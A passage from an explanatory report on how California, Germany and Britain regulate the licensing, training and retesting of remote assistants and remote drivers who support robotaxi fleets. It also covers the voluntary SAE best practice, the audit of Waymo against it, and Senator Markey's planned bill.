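The change would probably be gradual, because most recruits would still drive in their own time. It would be sharper among people who grew up using robotaxis and passed a driving test but rarely drove afterwards. They would meet a licence requirement without having the driving experience it is partly meant to guarantee.

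The companies could use their own recordings to fill this gap. Crundall's method needs only footage that stops at the right moment, and a robotaxi fleet records more traffic in a week than any driver sees in a lifetime. Motional's unlicensed agents might offer an early indication of whether training can replace driving experience, but there are too few of them for the company's report of no crashes to be strong evidence.

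### What the law asks of each role

California used to have a single role, the "remote operator", for people who supervised driverless test cars from a distance. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required remote operators to hold the proper class of licence for the vehicle (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicles Order to Adopt*). While drafting the rules, the department removed a requirement that they also complete the company's course for test drivers (California DMV, 2018). On its 2018 application form, Waymo was instead asked to certify that its operators had enough training to do their own job safely.

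California's new rules separate remote assistance from remote driving. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced their adoption on 28 April 2026, with some provisions taking effect later. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the requirements for staff, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends them from testing to commercial services.

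| Requirement in California | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Individual permit from the state | Yes | No |
| Driving licence | Valid for the past three years, with any endorsement the vehicle needs | Valid, with no minimum period and no country named |
| Driving record | Limits on violations, at-fault injury crashes and drink- or drug-driving | None stated |
| Training and certification by the company | For each driving task | For each type of request |
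| Fixed interval for retesting | None | None |

Both roles require an initial assessment of readiness for the specific work, so the state does demand some evidence of judgement. Companies must also remove anyone who stops meeting the conditions, which are a licence, a certificate and, for remote drivers, a clean record. A remote assistant whose diagnostic skill had faded would still qualify, so Waymo's recertification every six months goes further than the state requires.

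California's rules do not specify which country must issue a remote assistant's licence, and companies must record the jurisdiction that issued each one. A Philippine licence may well qualify, so the wording does not settle the licence dispute in Markey's favour. The rules contain no exemption for disability, however, and Motional's unlicensed agents apparently could not advise cars in California.

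German law requires a technical supervisor, who fills the remote assistant's role, to have an engineering or similar technical qualification. This is more relevant to diagnosis than anything a driving test covers, but it never has to be renewed and doesn't show that the supervisor can read a busy junction. A separate German regulation has permitted remote driving on a trial basis since December 2025. It treats the remote operator as the vehicle's driver, who therefore needs a driving licence.

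In Britain, the Law Commission's *Remote Driving* (2023) advised the government to license companies that provide remote driving and to prohibit driving from overseas for now. The Commission objected to overseas drivers mainly because British authorities would struggle to enforce the law against them, regardless of their skill. The advice covers people who drive a vehicle remotely or monitor it in order to intervene, so it would not apply to an assistant who only tells a car which lane is coned off.

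### The best practice and the audit

TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme against SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023). The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group within SAE, wrote the document, and Aurora says it led the work on the definitions. The document is voluntary and only makes suggestions about training, so it does not require companies to retest their staff.

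It also treats remote assistance as keeping vehicles moving, with no responsibility for safety. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, Koopman said that frequent calls for help might make a fleet expensive to run but would not make it unsafe. He saw the danger in a car that needs help and does not call for it. But the car in Austin did call, so the accuracy of assistants' answers, and any decline in it, also affects safety.

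Waymo (2025) reports that the audits of its remote assistance and safety case programmes took several months. Their result is useful evidence that Waymo trains people the way it claims. The announcement gives no figures on how accurately assistants answer, either when they qualify or a year later, and following the best practice would not by itself require Waymo to collect them.

Markey wants binding federal rules instead. On 31 March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) said he would soon introduce a bill with standards for assistants' location and qualifications, for latency and for reporting. He does not appear to have introduced it by early December. His office did not mention repeated tests of judgement, but a standard for qualifications could include them, and reporting rules could require companies to publish their results.
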